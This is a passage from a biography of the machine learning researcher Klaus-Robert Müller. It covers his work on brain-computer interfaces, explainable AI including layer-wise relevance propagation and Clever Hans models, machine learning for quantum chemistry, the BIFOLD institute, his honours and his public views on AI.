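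The small early studies made the problem look rarer than it is. In *A large scale screening study with a SMR-based BCI*, Sannelli, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019) analysed 80 newcomers tested in Berlin and Tübingen and found that 40% did not get above 70% accuracy, compared with two out of fourteen in the 2008 study. The larger study had fewer calibration examples per movement, but its size makes it the better guide to what a new user can expect.

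In *Neurophysiological predictor of SMR-based BCI performance* (2010), Blankertz, Sannelli and colleagues used data from the same 80 people to develop a way to predict failure. It measures the strength of the resting rhythm over the two hand areas and needs only two minutes of EEG from a person relaxing with open eyes. According to *Visuo-motor coordination ability predicts performance with brain-computer interfaces*, this measure explained 28% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11% for a test of two-handed coordination. Sannelli and colleagues report that a later study of 160 people confirmed the link with the resting rhythm.

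The measure leaves 72% of the variation unexplained, so it is more useful for choosing study volunteers than for turning patients away. The patient with the thumb button, for example, achieved the best control of the four even though his resting EEG lacked the usual rhythms.

Electrodes inside the brain avoid much of the blurring that makes scalp signals hard to read. In *sEEG-based brain-computer interfacing in a large adult and pediatric cohort* (2025), all participants could move a cursor in one dimension using depth electrodes near the brain's movement areas. Imagined movement worked best in a strip called the precentral gyrus. In the scalp study, 60% of newcomers passed the threshold. The difference suggests that many failures come from the limits of what EEG can pick up through the skull, but the comparison is loose because the people, tasks and criteria for control all differed. The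 participants with depth electrodes also had intact motor systems, so it is unclear how well the same implants would work after a stroke or in a disease such as ALS. Scalp systems remain less dependable for a given user, but they do not require surgery.

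## The TU Berlin chair, Korea University, BIFOLD and honours

When Müller took the machine learning chair at TU Berlin in 2006, he was already working on kernel methods and brain-computer interfaces. His subjects then widened, judging by the grants the Leopoldina lists. A DFG project on kernel-based learning ended in 2007, and later projects dealt with chemistry, gene recognition, malware and, from 2012, deep neural networks, which have many layers of units. He had written his thesis on neural networks, so this last subject was partly a return. He edited *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* (2012), a collection of chapters by many researchers, with Grégoire Montavon and Geneviève Orr. BIFOLD calls it his book and a standard reference.

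### Tracing a decision back through a network

A deep network can have millions of weights, and reading them does not explain why it labelled a picture "horse". Explainable AI (XAI) tries to find the reasons for such outputs. In an interview for the Bernstein Network's *The Berlin Institute for Foundations of Learning and Data BIFOLD* (2020), Müller dated his first paper on the subject to 2010 and said that XAI had emerged in Germany, especially in Berlin. That claim is too broad, since some medical expert systems of the 1970s could already list the rules behind a conclusion. His group has a much stronger claim to layer-wise relevance propagation, a widely used method for explaining neural networks. Sebastian Bach (now Lapuschkin), Alexander Binder, Montavon, the pathologist Frederick Klauschen, Müller and Wojciech Samek introduced it in *On pixel-wise explanations for non-linear classifier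 decisions by layer-wise relevance propagation* (2015).

The method starts from the network's output score and hands it back, layer by layer, to the units that produced it. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i, aᵢ is its activity and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. If the score for "horse" is 10 and three units contributed 6, 3 and 1 to it, those contributions are their relevances. If the first unit got twice as much input from pixel A as from pixel B, it passes 4 back to A and 2 to B. The total stays at 10 in every layer, and the pixels' final values form a heat map of the image. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become extremely large, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator.

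Heat maps can expose a "Clever Hans" model, which gives right answers for wrong reasons. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to small movements by people who knew the answer. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses well. Its heat maps were brightest over a photographer's tag at the edge of the picture. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the tag was removed, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when the tag was pasted on. The Bernstein Network's *Hector Science Award for Klaus-Robert Müller* (2024) says the tag was on most of the training images of horses, but the 2019 paper gives a figure of about one fifth. Test error could not reveal the fault, because the test images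 came from the same collection and carried the same tags. A heat map can reveal it, but a person still has to notice that the highlighted part is irrelevant.

Jacob Kauffmann, Müller, Samek, Montavon and colleagues extended this work to models that learn without labels, in one of the 2025 results that BIFOLD lists. They found Clever Hans effects in several such models for images, including medical ones. Developers often build many specialised programs on one such model, and all of them can inherit its shortcut. Samek, now also a professor at TU Berlin, and Montavon have been Müller's most regular partners in XAI.

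### Predicting the results of quantum chemistry

The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in a molecule, which determines the molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Chemists can solve it only approximately for all but the simplest systems, usually with density functional theory. According to BIFOLD, Müller thought of predicting the results with machine learning while on sabbatical in 2011 at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

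Müller already had a DFG project on machine learning in chemistry, dating from 2007, the year in which Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello published a neural network that learned energies from quantum calculations. In 2012, after the UCLA stay, Matthias Rupp, Alexandre Tkatchenko, Müller and Anatole von Lilienfeld published a single model for thousands of different molecules. It used only the charges and positions of the atomic nuclei to predict the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. The model was a kernel method, which compared each new molecule with those in the training set. Its average error was about 10 kilocalories per mole, ten times what chemists call chemical accuracy. In *Quantum-chemical insights from deep tensor neural networks* (2017), Schütt, Arbabzadah and three colleagues, including Müller and Tkatchenko, used a deep network to reach an error of about 1 kilocalorie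 per mole for molecules of moderate size.

BIFOLD says the acceleration is roughly 20 million times over "traditional methods", which it does not name. The comparison may be with density functional theory, which Müller said in a 2020 interview takes between five hours and seven days per molecule, while a trained model takes a millisecond. Five hours is 18 million milliseconds, close to BIFOLD's number, while seven days is about 600 million. The Bernstein Network's 2024 article gives 30 million, and BIFOLD's *Feynman Prize for Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* gives seven orders of magnitude, or 10 million. These figures are best read as rough estimates of the same speedup per prediction. They leave out the time needed to train the model and to run the slow calculations that supply its training examples, so the saving is largest when someone needs many predictions about similar molecules.

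Simulating a moving molecule is such a case, because the program must recalculate the forces after every tiny step. SO3LR, a recent model from Müller's and Tkatchenko's groups, does this for proteins and other large biological molecules in water. It uses a neural network for interactions between nearby atoms and simpler physical formulas for those over longer distances. Its training set contained about four million molecular structures.

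In BIFOLD's *Fundamental research shaping modern AI* (2026), Müller describes SO3LR and Atlas-2 as foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Atlas-2 analyses microscope images of tissue. Such a model has already learned what tissue generally looks like, so a hospital needs fewer labelled cases to adapt it to a particular disease. Klauschen is Müller's main partner in this medical work. The 2025 study *AI-powered spatial cell phenomics enhances risk stratification in non-small cell lung cancer* lists them as its last two authors, and BIFOLD presents it as a way to make patients' prognoses more precise.

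Research on explainability and chemistry has also begun to merge. In *Peering inside the black box* (2025), Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, with Müller and Cecilia Clementi as senior authors, applied relevance propagation to models of molecular forces. They divided the predicted energy into contributions from pairs, triples and larger groups of particles, so that chemists could check whether the interactions behind a prediction made physical sense.

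### Korea University

Since 2012 Müller has also been a distinguished professor at Korea University in Seoul. The Leopoldina connects the post with the World Class University project, a South Korean government programme. The programme aimed to make the country's universities more competitive and visible internationally by supporting selected graduate programmes, according to bMRI, a motivation research institute at Korea University that won its own grant. The plan included foreign professors such as Randolph Blake of Vanderbilt University, who served on the faculty of a new department in Seoul from 2009 to 2013, according to Seoul National University's *History*. The programme ended in 2013, a year after Müller's appointment, but he kept his post.

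His department there was Brain and Cognitive Engineering. According to Korea University's *History of Department*, the government approved it for the programme in December 2008, and it opened in September 2009. A 2018 lecture notice from the university still gives that affiliation. His 2019 biography for the engineering conference EMBC gives the department as "Cognitive Science and Engineering", probably a loose version of the same name. Berlin Science Week more recently listed him in the "Department of Artificial", evidently omitting the word "Intelligence".

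The joint papers are mostly about brain-computer interfaces. His main partner has been Seong-Whan Lee, who runs a pattern recognition laboratory at the university. No-Sang Kwak, Müller and Lee wrote *A convolutional neural network for steady state visual evoked potential classification* (2017), which concerns walking robots worn on the legs. The wearer looks at one of five lights, each flickering at a different rate between 9 and 17 times a second, and eight electrodes at the back of the head pick up the rhythm that the visual cortex produces at the same rate. Walking adds disturbance to the EEG, but the network still recognised the chosen light better than the established methods they tried. An operator steered the robot from a keyboard during these recordings, so they tested the recognition of commands, not the wearer's control of the robot.

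A second group worked with Byoung-Kyong Min. In *Decoding of top-down cognitive processing for SSVEP-controlled BMI*, Min, Dähne and colleagues (2016) showed people a grid of flickering lines and asked them to concentrate on those forming a particular letter. The program identified the letter about 36% of the time, roughly twice the rate of guessing. That is too low for practical use, but the users did not have to move their eyes, which some paralysed people cannot do.

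### From the Big Data Center to BIFOLD

Müller helped to run the two Berlin research centres that merged into BIFOLD in 2020. The Berlin Big Data Center started at TU Berlin in October 2014 with Müller as co-director, and in 2018 he became director of the new Berlin Center for Machine Learning. In 2020 he also became director of the Berlin unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning laboratories.

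The merger joined machine learning with data management, the study of how to store, search and process large amounts of data. Müller said in 2020 that the two disciplines had existed side by side in Berlin without interacting. This seems a little unfair to the Big Data Center, where he had worked with database researchers for more than five years.

His co-director is Volker Markl, who holds TU Berlin's chair in database systems. BIFOLD does not specify how they divide the work, but their chairs suggest that Müller is responsible for machine learning and Markl for data management.

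Sources give three dates for the start of Müller's directorship. He was already one of the directors when the two centres merged in 2020. BIFOLD dates his joint leadership with Markl from 1 July 2022, which most likely marks the start of the permanent institute, since permanent funding from the State of Berlin and the federal research ministry began that year. Berlin Science Week gives 2021, which matches no known change at BIFOLD and may be a mistake.

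BIFOLD is a central institute of both TU Berlin and the Charité, which gives its computer scientists a formal link to a large university hospital. In December 2025 it reported more than 200 researchers in 14 groups. It had filled four new professorships at TU Berlin and one at the Charité, and was advertising three more. BIFOLD counts itself among six national AI centres, while some biographies of Müller give the number as five. The lower figure includes only the permanently funded university centres, so it excludes the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which is a company.

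### Two sabbaticals at Google

Müller spent 2020/21 at Google Brain, Google's AI research division at the time, and 2024/25 at its successor, Google DeepMind, while keeping his Berlin chair. According to Berlin Science Week, he led a team both times.

One joint paper, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Vision models and people often disagree about which things are alike. To reduce this disagreement, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, among them Müller and several Google researchers, trained one model to imitate human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used its answers to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models agreed better with people and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

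### Honours and output

| Year | Award | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Olympus Prize | Pattern recognition |
| 2006 | Alcatel SEL research prize | Technical communication |
| 2014 | Berlin Science Prize (€40,000) | Statistical data analysis, support vector machines and brain-computer interfaces |
| 2017 | Vodafone Innovation Award | Research related to mobile communications |
| 2023 | Hector Science Award (€150,000) | Machine learning for neurotechnology, pathology and quantum chemistry |
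| 2024 | Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology, theory category | Faster prediction of molecules' quantum properties |
| 2026 | IEEE Neural Network Pioneer Award ($2,500) | Theory and practice of kernel-based learning |
| 2026 | Leibniz Prize (€2.5 million) | Theory of machine learning and its use in the natural sciences |

The table gives only the field for the Olympus, Alcatel and Vodafone prizes, because the biographies that mention them, such as the Politecnico di Milano's, do not name a specific achievement. Some sources date the Hector award to 2024, when the ceremony took place.

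The Leibniz Prize is by far the largest. The DFG's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prizes 2026* (2025) reports that its committee chose ten winners from 144 nominees, and that winners can spend the money on any research for up to seven years. Müller plans to use part of the money to connect his quantum chemistry models with laboratory experiments. He also wants to combine tissue images with protein measurements and radiology in his medical models.

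The wording of the IEEE award fits his publications best. The award honours work at least 15 years old, according to BIFOLD's *Pioneer Award for Klaus-Robert Müller*. Its wording, "kernel-based learning", covers kernel PCA and the 2001 survey without implying that he invented the support vector machine.

Müller has been a member of the Leopoldina since 2012 and of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy since 2017, when he also became an external scientific member of the Max Planck Society. He joined acatech, the national academy of engineering, in 2021, though Berlin Science Week gives the year as 2022.

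In December 2025, BIFOLD listed more than 600 peer-reviewed publications for Müller, over 171,000 citations and an h-index of 168, meaning that 168 of his publications have at least 168 citations each. A co-authored paper counts in full for each author, so these figures include papers that others led, such as Schölkopf's on kernel PCA. BIFOLD also counts 48 former group members who became professors, and more than 20 start-ups with over 500 jobs in Berlin. TU Berlin had put the number of jobs at over 300 in 2014. In 2020, Müller spoke of 14 to 16 companies with at least 500 employees in total, so either the number of jobs has levelled off since then or the figure has not been updated.

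### His public views

Müller talks mostly about AI as a research tool. In the Hector Fellow Academy's *New Video Portrait* (2026), he compares bringing AI into the sciences to giving gold miners shovels so they can dig for another hundred years. He welcomes specialised foundation models such as his own but warns against concentrating on them, because "AI is far richer than just foundation models". He also insists that young scientists must still learn the mathematical and technical basics of their field, because otherwise they cannot judge whether an AI-generated result is correct.

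His most detailed comments on regulation are in the Leopoldina's *Interview "Between the poles of depth of analysis and speed of reaction"*, which he and the computer scientist Thomas Lengauer gave before the academy's 2025 conference on AI. He compared regulating AI to cybersecurity, where no solution is final and the rules have to keep adapting. He also objected to setting academics against industry, saying that many people in industry have ethical principles and want safe products. Five years earlier, after leading an academy project on privacy and big data, he had called for new rules to protect personal data but did not want them to put young companies out of business.

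Müller bluntly criticised German research policy in VDE dialog's *We could achieve much more!* (2022). He said that colleagues in Montreal received at least ten times as much funding as his centre, that Germany had far too few AI professors, and that most of its investors were about as daring as a small-town bank. He rejected the idea that German universities do too much theory. He argued that solid theoretical training is practical in AI because a new algorithm can be in a company's product within two weeks, whereas an innovation in a car takes years.

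He has said little in public about large-scale risks from AI. He warns most often about Clever Hans models, especially in medicine, and his remedy is XAI. *AI Expert Prof. Müller on XAI* (Fähndrich, Povalej and colleagues, 2022), an interview with him on police uses of AI, also covers the ethics of such systems. When the Leopoldina's interviewer asked in 2025 whether AI was outsmarting humans, he answered "Not at all" and called the systems supporting tools. Lengauer warned in the same conversation that people could misuse AI in catastrophic ways. Müller's lecture in Vienna on 22 September 2026 was on understanding. The abstract, in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AI for the Sciences* (2026), lists applications in medicine and chemistry, ways of learning from a model by explaining it, and a brief look at limitations, but does not mention regulation or catastrophic risk.
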